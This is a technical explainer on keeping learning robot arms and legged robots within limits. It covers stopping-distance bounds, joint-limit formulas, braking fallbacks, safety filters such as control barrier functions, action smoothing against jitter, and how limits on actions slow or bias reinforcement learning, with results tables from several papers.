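An arm moving at speed $v$ that can decelerate at $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Franka Robotics limits the gripper of its newer arm, the Franka Research 3, to an acceleration of 9 m/s². The gripper therefore needs at least 5.6 cm to stop from 1 m/s, and at least 50 cm from the arm's top speed of 3 m/s. If it is 3 cm from a boundary and approaching at 1 m/s, no command can keep it inside.

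To prevent this, the permitted speed has to shrink as the robot approaches the limit. At a distance $d$, it must stay below $\sqrt{2ad}$. The arm's documentation gives a version of this rule for each joint. Towards the upper limit $q_{\max}$, the highest permitted speed is

$$\dot q_{\max}(q) = \min\left(\dot q_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{\text{dec}}\,(q_{\max}-q)} - \dot q_{\text{offset}}\right)\right).$$

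The base joint has an overall speed limit $\dot q_{\max}$ of 2.62 rad/s, an assumed deceleration $\ddot q_{\text{dec}}$ of 6 rad/s² and an offset of 0.66 rad/s. It may turn towards a position limit at up to 1.79 rad/s when it is 0.5 rad away, and at up to 0.44 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad away. The offset adds a margin by reducing the permitted speed to zero about 2 degrees before the position limit. The second joint's assumed deceleration is much lower, at 2.6 rad/s², so it can use its full speed only when it is at least 1.6 rad from the position limit it is approaching.

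The company also suggests simpler limits that don't depend on position. For the base joint, these are 2 rad/s and a range that stops 0.55 radians short of each end. The shorter range removes 19% of the joint's travel. The 2 rad/s limit is also slightly higher than the 1.92 rad/s that the formula permits at the edge of that range.

*VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm with limits on position, velocity and torque can stay within them from some posture and velocity, it can also do so from the same posture with every joint velocity scaled down by the same factor. The proof replays the safe motion more slowly, which requires a blend of the original torques and those that hold the arm still. It therefore fails if the torque limit is too low to support the load.

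The stopping-distance formula also assumes constant deceleration, which a real motor may not achieve. *VRA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) explains that strong braking needs a large current, which at high speed quickly uses up the voltage available to the motor. Braking is therefore weak at first and strengthens as the joint slows. For example, a joint turning at 2.62 rad/s that brakes at 3 rad/s² down to half that speed, and at 6 rad/s² from then on, would need 1.0 radians to stop, compared with 0.57 radians at a constant 6 rad/s². In tests on electric actuators and a wheeled four-legged robot, commands that ignored this effect caused vibration or task failure near joint limits. Limiting acceleration to what the motor's voltage could produce reduced the vibration.

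### Actions that always leave room to brake

An action can stay within a joint's limits and still make a later violation inevitable, because a policy that acts ten times a second can't correct its course between decisions. Suppose a joint is 0.2 radians from its limit, turning towards it at 1 rad/s, and can brake at up to 3 rad/s². It needs 0.167 radians to stop. If it coasts until the next decision, it breaks no limit but has only 0.1 radians left, which is too little to stop in. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) handles this by comparing the speed at the end of the next step with the distance that will remain then.

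Limits on jerk lengthen the stopping distance, because braking can't reach full strength at once. Take a joint that moves at 1 rad/s and can brake at up to 10 rad/s². With immediate full braking, it stops in 0.05 radians. If its deceleration can grow by at most 100 rad/s² per second, it travels nearly twice as far, even without counting the gradual release of braking at the end.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, developed an action space that respects position, velocity, acceleration and jerk limits together. For each joint, it works as follows:

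1. The software calculates the highest acceleration at the next decision that satisfies each of the four limits, and keeps the smallest of these values. It finds the lowest permitted acceleration in the same way.
2. The policy's action, between -1 and 1, selects a value within this range through the mapping above.
3. The software changes the acceleration in a straight line from its present value to the new one, which avoids jumps.
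4. It integrates the acceleration to obtain velocities and positions, and sends them to the joint's controller.

The position limit is the most complicated part of the first step. The highest safe acceleration is the one after which the joint, braking as hard as permitted, stops exactly at the limit. The braking must respect the acceleration and jerk limits, and it can change only when the policy makes a decision. Kiemel and Kröger derive formulas for this acceleration, so the software doesn't have to find it by trial and error. With this bound, at least one valid acceleration remains at every future decision, even if the policy always picks the most extreme action.

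They compared the method with reward penalties on a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm. The task was to keep every joint moving as fast as possible, which pushes the arm against its limits. The table gives results for 1,000 trajectories per method at 20 decisions a second, with the highest position and speed relative to their limits.

| Method | Average speed (best possible: 0.92) | Trajectories that broke a limit | Highest position | Highest speed |
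|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible mapping | 0.88 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty that grows near a limit | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| No reward while beyond a limit | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The policies trained with penalties were slower and still broke limits. The difference would probably be smaller on a task that didn't reward speed, but penalties still wouldn't affect the random actions at the start of training, whereas the mapping works from the first action. Like other limits on commands, however, the mapping guarantees only that the planned motion stays within the limits, not that the actual motion does.

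Alizadeh Kolagar and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the safe speed at each distance from the limits before training starts. They designed their method for a large hydraulic-style crane arm, which vibrates strongly when its motion changes suddenly.

### Braking trajectories as a fallback

Joint limits are relatively easy to handle because each joint has its own. Collisions and torques depend on all the joints, since the torque one joint needs depends on how the others move. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022), the software therefore simulates each action before the robot performs it, adds a braking trajectory that brings the whole robot to rest, and checks the combined motion for collisions and excessive torques. The robot performs the action only if the check succeeds. Otherwise,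 it starts the braking trajectory that passed the check one decision earlier.

This guarantees safety by induction. A robot at rest away from obstacles is safe, and it begins a motion only if it has a checked way to stop. The policy can therefore explore freely, provided the simulation matches reality and the obstacles stay where they are.

The table shows results from 900 simulated episodes per setting. In each episode, the two arms of ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot, had to reach as many targets as possible without hitting each other.

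| Setting | Targets reached per episode | Episodes with a collision | Decisions replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, no check | 0.07 | 75.0% | – |
| Trained and run without the check | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Trained without the check, run with it | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and run with the check | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |

The second row shows that a policy can be good at a task and still collide in most episodes. Calculating rewards from the planned motion, which the robot can follow closely when it doesn't collide, raised the last result to 17.60 targets.

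The torque check also worked. When Kiemel and Kröger reduced the torque limits of a simulated industrial arm by 40%, a policy with only the collision check exceeded them in 52.3% of episodes. With the torque check, the policy never exceeded them, but the number of targets it reached fell from 8.9 to 8.2. The drop was larger for two arms sharing a workspace, from 8.43 targets to 6.18.

The software aimed to keep 1 cm between objects, but a four-armed robot came within 0.19 cm of a collision, partly because the software checked the planned motion only 100 times a second. For this robot, simulating both kinds of violation also took longer than the motion itself. The checks could run in real time for a single physical Kuka arm. When the researchers turned a monitor so that it blocked a target, the arm stopped before touching the monitor.

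Stopping isn't always safe when obstacles move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) give the example of balls thrown at a robot arm, which may be hit if it stays still. They replace the braking trajectory with a second policy trained to dodge obstacles, and simulate that policy a fixed number of steps ahead. This weakens the guarantee because the robot may start in a position from which the second policy can't escape, a collision may occur just after the simulated period, or an obstacle may move unpredictably. For unpredictable obstacles, they train a network to estimate the probability of a collision, but the network's errors add another risk.

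### Three ways to enforce a workspace box

Suppose the gripper is 1 cm from the wall of its workspace box, and an action would move it 3 cm towards the wall and 2 cm along it. The simplest response is to clip the setpoint to the box, which leaves a move of 1 cm towards the wall and 2 cm along it. The gripper slides along the wall and the trial continues. This works well for a slow arm with small actions, but a gripper already moving towards the wall at 1 m/s needs 5.6 cm to stop, so it overshoots by more than 4 cm.

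Ending the episode when the gripper crosses the wall is also easy, and it discourages the policy from going there again, but by then the gripper is already outside. With this method, the box has to be smaller than the safe region by at least the stopping distance plus the distance the gripper travels before the software reacts.

The third option is a constraint filter that replaces the command with the nearest permitted one. Such filters often use control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the distance to a boundary may shrink. In the simplest version, the speed towards the wall can't exceed $\alpha d$, where $d$ is the remaining distance and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm away, but only 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The filter doesn't change the gripper's motion along the wall.

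This rule works only if the arm can brake hard enough to follow it. A gripper whose speed stays at $\alpha d$ decelerates at $\alpha$ times its speed, which is 10 m/s² at 1 m/s, slightly more than the Franka arm's limit. Muraccioli and colleagues therefore constrain acceleration and include the torque limits in the same calculation. For a joint angle $q$ with upper limit $q_+$, they require

$$\ddot q \le -\lambda\,\dot q + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_+ - q),$$

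where $\lambda$ sets how late and sharply the joint may brake and $\zeta$, which is at least 1, makes the approach more cautious. With $\lambda$ at 20 per second and $\zeta$ at 1, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit may keep turning at 0.5 rad/s. At 1 rad/s it has to brake at 10 rad/s² or more.

For a single flat wall, projection is clipping with a bound that tightens near the wall. It becomes more useful when several constraints apply at once, for example when the gripper is close to a table and the elbow is close to a shelf, because one calculation can satisfy them all. The calculation can also show that no command satisfies them all, and the designer has to decide what the robot does in that case.

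### What a box around the gripper leaves out

A box around the gripper doesn't restrict the rest of the arm. The Franka robot's upper arm and forearm are about 32 and 38 cm long. With the wrist fixed half a metre from the shoulder, the elbow can still swing around a circle with a radius of about 24 cm, as far as the joint limits allow, so it could move nearly half a metre sideways. If the gripper holds a 20 cm screwdriver, the tip can stick out of the box by 20 cm. A fixed box also doesn't protect a person who reaches into it.

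Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris (2021), in *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, measured how often the rest of a robot arm collides or violates a joint limit when a policy commands only the gripper's motion and stiffness. They trained policies for a simulated seven-joint Kinova arm on three tasks, then added two spherical obstacles at random positions and ran each task 100 times. Each run ended at the first such failure.

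| Task | Collisions, gripper commands only | Collisions, with avoidance for the whole arm | Joint-limit violations, gripper commands only | Joint-limit violations, with avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 56 | 25 | 44 | 22 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Without avoidance, nearly every run ended in a violation. The improved controller places points along the arm and adds damping when one of them moves towards an obstacle. It also steers joints away from their limits. The controller weighs these behaviours against the policy's command, so it reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. It also needs the exact position and shape of every obstacle. The average reward for opening the door fell by more than a third.

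### Filters that cover more of the robot

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, extended the workspace box to cover more of the arm. They placed spheres over the critical parts of a Franka arm and required every sphere to stay inside the box and outside boxes drawn around obstacles. A sphere of radius $r$ has to keep its centre at least $r$ from each wall. They enforced this with a method called ATACOM, which computes

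$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a.$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action and $s$ the robot's state. The matrix $B$ reshapes the action so that the arm moves along a constraint rather than through it. The first term compensates for changes in the constraints that the action doesn't cause, and the second pushes the arm back if it has violated a constraint.

The policy was π0, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The team fine-tuned it on about 300 demonstrations of putting fruit, balls and other objects into a box. The policy acted 15 times a second, and the ATACOM filter updated its corrections 60 times a second. Without the filter, the physical arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, although the demonstrations were all safe. With the filter, all its trajectories were safe. The policy succeeded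 about as often on average, but took 25 seconds per task instead of 23. On the easiest task it succeeded more often with the filter, because it no longer spoiled its grasp by hitting the table.

These results depend on accurate constraints. The researchers located the obstacles with several depth cameras and marked out the boxes themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot could identify hazards on its own. An object in the gripper would also need its own spheres.

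*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a filter that finds and follows a hazard automatically. A vision-language model names an object that the robot shouldn't touch, and depth cameras locate it. The filter encloses the object in an ellipsoid and tracks its movement in the camera image. It also encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and projects each command to keep them clear of the hazard.

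In simulations with π0.5, a successor to π0, the share of episodes in which the robot caused the hazard to move more than 1 mm fell from 65.62% without the filter to 27.27% with it. When only direct contact between the robot and the hazard was counted, the share fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. In a separate test with stationary hazards, disturbances fell from 31.31% with only the gripper covered to 25.19% with all five ellipsoids, which also covered the wrist and forearm. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

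Better cameras alone wouldn't remove the remaining collisions. In one simulated condition, the filter reduced disturbances from 45.99% to 22.44%, and giving it the hazard's exact shape and motion only lowered them to 18.43%. The filter uses no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how a gripper command moves the other links. If no command satisfies the constraints, the robot executes the policy's original action, so the filter gives no protection in the most difficult situations. The simulated hazards also moved at only 5 cm per second, far slower than a person's hand.

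Muraccioli and colleagues' filter covers joint position, velocity and torque, as well as collisions between parts of the robot. They tested it on a physical seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm by starting a policy from a posture it hadn't encountered in training. The arm exceeded a joint limit and triggered a safety shutdown without the filter, but stayed within the limits with it. The filter did not measurably change the arm's path in ordinary reaching movements.

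The physical H1 humanoid was a harder test, partly because the mass in its official model was off by more than 8 kg. The walking policy had already learned to avoid some violations but still produced 10.04 per second across all joints, which the filter reduced to 0.80. Most of the improvement came from eliminating 8.97 torque violations per second, which simple clipping could also have done. Velocity violations only fell from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and they rose to 1.32 with a version of the filter designed to preserve the policy's accelerations instead of its torques.

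In simulation, where the model was exact, both versions eliminated every violation in the same walking test. The theory predicts that if model errors can change a joint's acceleration by up to $\delta$, its velocity can exceed the limit by up to $\delta/\lambda$. With $\delta$ at 2 rad/s² and $\lambda$ at 20 per second, the excess can reach 0.1 rad/s.

The guarantee also fails when the constraints conflict. On simulated uneven ground, the filter found no solution in about 5% of cases with one version and 11% with the other. The researchers tried two fallbacks, damping the joints or returning to the policy with clipped torques, and neither was clearly better. The robot could fall even when the filter always found a solution. Under the aggressive speed commands on flat ground, the filter prevented every violation and extended the median trial from 2.59 seconds to about 3 seconds, but the humanoid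 fell in every trial.

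## Does smoothing the actions protect the robot?

A policy can respect every limit on speed, torque and position and still reverse its command at each decision. These rapid reversals, called jitter, wear out gears, heat motors and shake the machine. Engineers suppress jitter by filtering the actions, using smoother exploration noise or penalising abrupt changes during training. On physical robots, smoother policies have drawn less current and moved with lower joint torques, but there is little direct evidence that parts last longer. Heavy filtering also adds a danger, because it delays the robot's movement when it needs to retreat.

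### Where jitter comes from

Early in training, exploration is the main cause of jerky commands. The usual method adds an independent random number to each action, so the command can jump between extremes from one decision to the next. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports shaky motion from this method on three real robots, and warns that it can damage motors. The method also explores poorly, because the robot's inertia evens out fast changes. Successive pushes may cancel, so the motors work hard while the arm stays roughly where it was.

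Jitter can continue after exploration ends because a trained policy may react sharply to small changes in its observations. Suppose the action changes by 50 for each radian of measured error. If the sensor is off by 0.01 radians, the action shifts by 0.5, a quarter of its range. If the sensor error changes sign at every reading, the shift does too.

Policies can jitter even when the sensors are perfect. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) set up a toy task in which each action moves a point directly towards or away from a goal. The best action equals the remaining distance. The standard algorithms they tried instead learned to act at nearly full strength in one direction or the other, and the actions oscillated as the point tracked the goal. They also found that policies that act much faster than the machine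 can respond are more prone to jitter.

Torque reversals damage gearboxes because gears have a small gap between their teeth, known as backlash. When the torque reverses, a tooth crosses the gap and strikes the tooth on the other side. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* identifies these strikes as the source of gearbox fatigue in Leo, a two-legged walking robot. Reversals also heat the motors. A motor's heat rises with the square of the current, and torque is proportional to current, so a motor that alternates between 10 and -10 Nm heats up as much as one that holds a steady 10 Nm, even though it barely moves the joint.

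### What a filter delays

A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The one in Sangwan and Zhang's simulated arm is an exponential moving average:

$$y_t = 0.2\,a_t + 0.8\,y_{t-1}$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's action and $y_t$ is the action the robot executes. If the actions are independent noise, this filter cuts their typical size to a third and the typical jump between successive actions to about a seventh. It needs no training and works from the first random action.

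The price is delay. Suppose the executed action has settled at 1, full strength forwards, and the policy switches to -1 because it needs to retreat. At 15 decisions a second, the filter responds like this:

| Decisions since the switch | Time elapsed | Share of the reversal executed | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 s | 36% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 49% | 0.02 |
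| 4 | 0.27 s | 59% | -0.18 |
| 5 | 0.33 s | 67% | -0.34 |

The robot is still commanded to advance for three decisions. If the actions are joint velocities with a maximum of 0.51 rad/s, a gripper 80 cm from the joint travels another 2.5 cm in that time. This could trap a finger or bend a connector that the gripper has just touched.

Commanding a stop works even less well than commanding a retreat. If the policy switches from 1 to 0, the executed actions fade through 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, which add up to four full-strength actions, so the gripper moves another 11 cm. An emergency stop therefore has to act after the filter.

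The delay depends on the decision rate as well as the weight of 0.2. At 150 decisions a second, the same filter would complete 67% of a reversal in 0.03 seconds, but it would also let through vibrations at ten times the frequency.

A Butterworth filter separates slow from fast changes more cleanly. For a vibration of frequency $f$, it multiplies the amplitude by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

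where $f_c$ is the cut-off frequency and $n$, the order, sets how steeply the filter cuts. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, used one with a cut-off of 4 Hz on Cassie, a 31 kg two-legged robot whose policy makes 33 decisions a second. A second-order filter with this cut-off keeps 99.8% of a 1 Hz motion and only 6% of a 16 Hz vibration, which is about the fastest that such a policy can produce. It delays slow motions by about 0.06 seconds. The moving average in the example delays them by 0.27 seconds, because its cut-off is only about 0.5 Hz.

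Li and colleagues trained Cassie in simulation to jump on the spot with and without the filter, keeping all other settings the same. The robot learned to jump in both cases, but without the filter its motion jittered and it earned a lower reward. A stronger reward for smoothness could have compensated, but they warn that too strong a reward may teach the robot to stand still instead of jumping. They use both the filter and a smoothness reward, because the filter smooths only the commands and the robot itself can still oscillate.

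### Why the policy has to know the filter's state

A filter's output depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. With the moving average above, an action of -1 produces 0.6 if the previous output was 1, but -1 if the previous output was -1. The joint angles and velocities may be identical in the two cases, so a policy that observes only those can't distinguish them. A policy that can't observe the level of its energy tank has the same problem.

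The remedy is to add the filter's memory to the policy's observations. An exponential moving average needs one extra number per action, the previous output, while a plain average over the last ten actions needs the previous nine actions. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, policies trained with a filter but without this history could fail to learn at all. With the history, they had some success on simple tasks but not on a drone. Training with a filter did work on Cassie, whose policy observes the last two seconds of actions and measurements and can infer from them what the filter is doing.

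Adding a filter to a trained policy is also risky. In the toy task, the ideal policy reaches the goal in one step. With the 0.2 filter behind it, the point overshoots by 48% and swings back and forth before it settles. When Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained policy for this task, a moving average and a median filter caused minor overshoot and oscillation, while a third common type made the policy lose control completely. A policy should therefore train with the filter it will use later.

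### Smoother exploration noise

Designers can also smooth the noise and leave the policy's own decisions alone. A common form is

$$n_t = \beta\,n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $n_t$ is the noise added to the action, $\sigma$ its typical size, $\varepsilon_t$ a fresh random number and $\beta$ the share carried over from the previous decision. This is a step-by-step version of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. If the policy decides to retreat, its command goes through without delay.

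With $\beta$ at 0.8, the jumps between successive noise values are 55% smaller than with independent noise of the same size. But the noise pushes in one direction for longer. If the actions are velocities, it typically carries the arm three times as far over a long period. This helps the robot discover new situations but makes collisions and falls more likely. In the comparison on Leo, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise led to the highest total reward. That study counted falls separately from gear fatigue, which matters because noise that reduces gear fatigue may still make the robot fall.

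*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* makes the exploration noise depend on the robot's state instead of drawing new noise at each step. Within one attempt, the same state gets the same noise, so the noise changes smoothly as long as the state does. Three physical robots (a tendon-driven robot, a four-legged one and a model car) learned with this method without a simulator or a filter.

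*Fade to... Red?* (2026) varies the smoothness of exploration noise during training. Noise whose power falls with frequency as $1/f^c$ is called white when $c$ is 0, pink when it is 1 and red when it is 2, and a higher $c$ means slower, smoother noise. Of 50 schedules, raising $c$ from 0.75 to 1.25 gave the fastest learning, and raising it from 0.75 to 1 gave the best final performance. Most of the overall gain in learning came from a single reaching task, and many differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. All four tasks were simulated, and the jerk figures are for the commands, not the motion of an arm.

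### Penalties in the reward and in the policy

The simplest way to train for smoothness is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

A robot that never moves incurs no penalty, so too large a $\lambda$ encourages standing still. The learning algorithm also must learn the benefit of smoothness indirectly, through its estimates of future reward.

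Mysore and colleagues moved the penalty into the function that the algorithm optimises when it adjusts the policy. Their method, CAPS, adds two terms:

$$L_T = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert, \qquad L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

Here $\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's output in state $s_t$, and $\bar s_t$ is a random state close to it. The first term discourages sudden changes over time, and the second discourages sharp reactions to sensor noise. The algorithm can directly calculate how each network weight affects both terms. But the terms apply to the policy's output before exploration noise is added, so, like other penalties, they don't protect the robot from its first random actions.

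CAPS draws its nearby states from a region of the same size everywhere, although a robot sometimes has to react sharply, for example when a foot lands. Newer methods choose which states to compare based on the robot's actual motion. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) presents ASAP, which counts two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. An extra output of the network predicts the next action from the previous state, and a penalty pulls the actual action towards that prediction.

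ASAP also penalises the second difference, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, a term taken from an earlier method called Grad-CAPS. The second difference is zero for a steady ramp of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, but its size is always 0.2 for a zigzag of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1. A penalty on the change from one action to the next would be the same for both sequences, even though only the zigzag is jitter.

L2C2, a method from 2022, compares the policy's output in one state with its output at a random point near the robot's path to the next state. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the original barely smoothed anything, for three reasons:

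1. It gave less weight to comparisons with distant points and measured distance by whichever sensor reading differed most. With dozens of readings, at least one almost always differs a lot, so nearly every comparison received close to the minimum weight. The new version rescales the distance.
2. Its measure of disagreement between two outputs couldn't exceed 1, so the learning signal vanished where the outputs disagreed most. The new measure has no upper limit.
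3. It averaged the penalty over all the states in a batch, which diluted the worst cases.

To correct the third fault, they combine the individual penalties $\ell_i$ as

$$L = T\,\ln \sum_i e^{\,\ell_i/T}$$

with $T$ set to their average. Suppose nine states have a penalty of 0.1 and one has a penalty of 2. Under averaging, the bad state has a tenth of the influence on the update. Under the new formula it has 99%.

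### Smoother curves in simulation

The most direct comparison of where to put the penalty is in *Athena-WBC*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained policies for a simulated 80 kg humanoid to imitate recorded human movements. The table shows success on 227 demanding clips held out from training and three measures of how abruptly the actions changed.

| Where the smoothness penalty is | Success | Action rate | Action jerk | Share of action power at 8–25 Hz |
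|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.9% |
| Nowhere | 95.3% | 1.46 | 2.01 | 6.3% |
| In the policy's loss, CAPS | 93.3% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.1% |
| In the policy's loss, second difference | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.7% |

Removing the reward penalties cut the failure rate from 8.2% to 4.7%, but action jerk quadrupled, and Jiang and colleagues consider the result unfit for a real robot. The second-difference penalty kept the actions almost as smooth as the reward penalties did, and retained a little under half of the gain in success. Part of that gain may be unrelated to smoothness, because the reward version also penalised effort, such as large torques and fast joint movement.

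Later training undid some of the smoothness. After the team combined several policies into one and trained it further, its action rate was 1.03, nearly double that of the version with reward penalties. Some motions also had a slow sway that stronger smoothness penalties didn't remove. At 50 decisions a second, a 0.5 Hz sway has a second difference about 350 times smaller than that of a 10 Hz vibration of the same amplitude, so it adds very little to the penalty.

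Kwak and Hwang also tested ASAP only in simulation. When they added just the prediction part to an existing algorithm, a score for high-frequency action fell by 17% for a hopping robot and 14% for a walking one, while the reward stayed about the same. Neither paper shows how much longer a gearbox would last.

### Measurements on physical robots

The clearest hardware result comes from the original CAPS experiment. Mysore and colleagues trained flight controllers in simulation, ran them on a real quadrotor, and compared them with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller that jittered badly enough to overheat motors.

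| Controller | Average current | Average error in rotation speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 22.87 A | 5.19°/s |
| Conventional controller, no learning | 8.07 A | 5.01°/s |
| CAPS, first term only | 7.59 A | 7.82°/s |
| CAPS, second term only | 4.59 A | 14.85°/s |
| CAPS, both terms | 4.86 A | 9.28°/s |

With both CAPS terms, the drone used almost 80% less power than with Neuroflight. This reduced the load on the motors, but the drone also followed the pilot's commands less accurately, so some of the saving may come from weaker corrections. The two learned controllers were also trained with different rewards, so CAPS may not account for the whole difference.

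Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesigned L2C2 on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in ten runs of a fixed sequence of speed commands. The smoothed policy followed the commands about as well as the unsmoothed one, with lower joint velocities and torques and less mechanical work. The body also accelerated less vertically, which suggests softer footfalls. These improvements came on top of the usual smoothness rewards, which were used to train both policies. When the researchers removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the unsmoothed policy fell and the smoothed one kept walking. However, stronger smoothing settings reduced the performance of a simulated four-legged robot whose task was to move as fast as possible.

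The drone and the Go2 ran policies that were already trained, so neither experiment tests whether smoothing protects a robot while it learns by trial and error. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) comes closer. Its two-armed mobile robot first learned a set of basic movements in a rough simulator, with penalties for large actions, large changes in action, collisions and excessive force. It then learned four tasks on the physical machine, including wiping a whiteboard, in 50 minutes each. It broke safety constraints 5 times in total, compared with 45 for a policy that learned from scratch with *SERL*. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of penalising large changes in action from the effects of the other three penalties or of practising in simulation.

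Only the work on the robot Leo deals directly with wear during learning. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, found that Leo's gears fail faster in the first phase of learning than later, when the robot is refining its walk. In a conference paper with the same title, Meijdam, Plooij and Caarls (2013) compared an unfiltered learning algorithm with five ways of filtering the actions or the choice of possible actions. Filtering can lengthen the expected time between failures during exploration, but this time was calculated from the robot's motions rather than measured from actual gearbox failures.

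## How do limits slow or bias learning?

Limiting a robot to small actions slows learning because random movements then take a long time to get it anywhere. Small actions can also make learning possible, since a robot that flails or keeps falling collects little useful experience. Clipping gives many different actions the same effect, which adds noise to the learning signal. It also biases learning if the software uses the action the policy chose in place of the one the robot carried out, or the reverse.

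### The cost of small steps

Suppose a gripper is 30 cm from an object and each action moves it 1 cm. A policy that moves straight to the object takes 30 steps. A policy that steps forwards or backwards at random takes 900 steps on average to get 30 cm from its starting point, because typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. At ten steps a second, the random policy takes 90 seconds instead of 3, and half the time the gripper ends up 30 cm in the wrong direction.

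Shrinking the step size by some factor multiplies the number of decisions the random walk needs by the square of that factor. With 2 cm steps it takes 225 decisions, and with 2 mm steps it takes 22,500, or almost 38 minutes. Finding one particular object in three dimensions takes even longer.

Designers can speed up exploration without allowing more force. Exploration noise that keeps 80% of its previous value at each step carries the arm about three times as far, which cuts the 900 steps to roughly 100. *SERL*'s setpoint clipping allows large actions in free space and shortens them only on contact. Demonstrations also help, because the policy doesn't have to find the object by chance.

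### When small steps help

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* reports that small actions greatly improved exploration for a simulated arm that screws in table legs and inserts pegs. When actions were large or specified absolute positions, the arm moved wildly and failed to learn. The arm tolerated larger actions at the wrist, where movement has a more local effect than at the base. The researchers therefore allowed more rotation about the last axis, which encouraged the twisting needed to screw in the legs.

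This result is consistent with the random-walk calculation because the simulator started many attempts with the gripper already touching the object or the object almost in place, so the arm rarely had to cross 30 cm by chance. Small steps kept the arm near the object, where it could discover something useful. A physical robot that starts every attempt from the same distant pose doesn't have this advantage.

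Large random actions make legged robots fall. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 entirely on the physical robot, where each fall risked damage and took 5 to 10 seconds, enough time for 100 to 200 decisions. An earlier system had kept the joint targets close to a standing pose. This narrow range made walking easy to learn, and the robot walked within 20 minutes. But it also ruled out fast walking, and the robot's top speed was below 0.1 m/s.

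Smith and colleagues start with a narrow range and widen it during training. When the learning algorithm updates the policy, it maximises

$$Q(s,a) - 10\sum_i \max(0,\ |a_i| - \epsilon)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, $a_i$ is the action for joint $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the current soft limit. If $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and one joint's action is 0.5, the penalty is 2. The soft limit grows by a fixed amount at every step. Meanwhile a second network learns to predict the robot's next state. If its error passes a threshold, perhaps because the robot has walked onto unfamiliar ground, the software cuts the soft limit to 90% of its current value.

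After about 80 minutes of training, this robot walked 1.4 times as fast as one with fixed narrow limits. On surfaces such as a ramp, a foam mattress and thick grass, it was about twice as fast on average. The new system also reinitialises its networks from time to time, so the growing range may not explain the whole gain. The penalty only discourages large actions, and a policy can still exceed the soft limit, so the robot also needs hard limits. Smith and colleagues state that their main aim was efficient learning, not a formal safety guarantee.

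### How clipping adds noise

Many algorithms draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and learn its mean $\mu$ and sometimes its standard deviation $\sigma$. One of them is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard choice for training in simulators. These policy gradient methods move the mean towards actions that turned out well. In the simplest version, an action $u$ contributes

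$$Q\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

to the update of the mean. If $u$ was above the mean and the result was good, the mean rises.

With a mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an upper limit of 1, about 84% of the samples lie above 1, and the robot executes all of them as exactly 1. Samples of 1.2 and 2 therefore produce the same motion and result. But the fraction in the formula is -1.2 for the first and +2 for the second, so the first lowers the mean and the second raises it.

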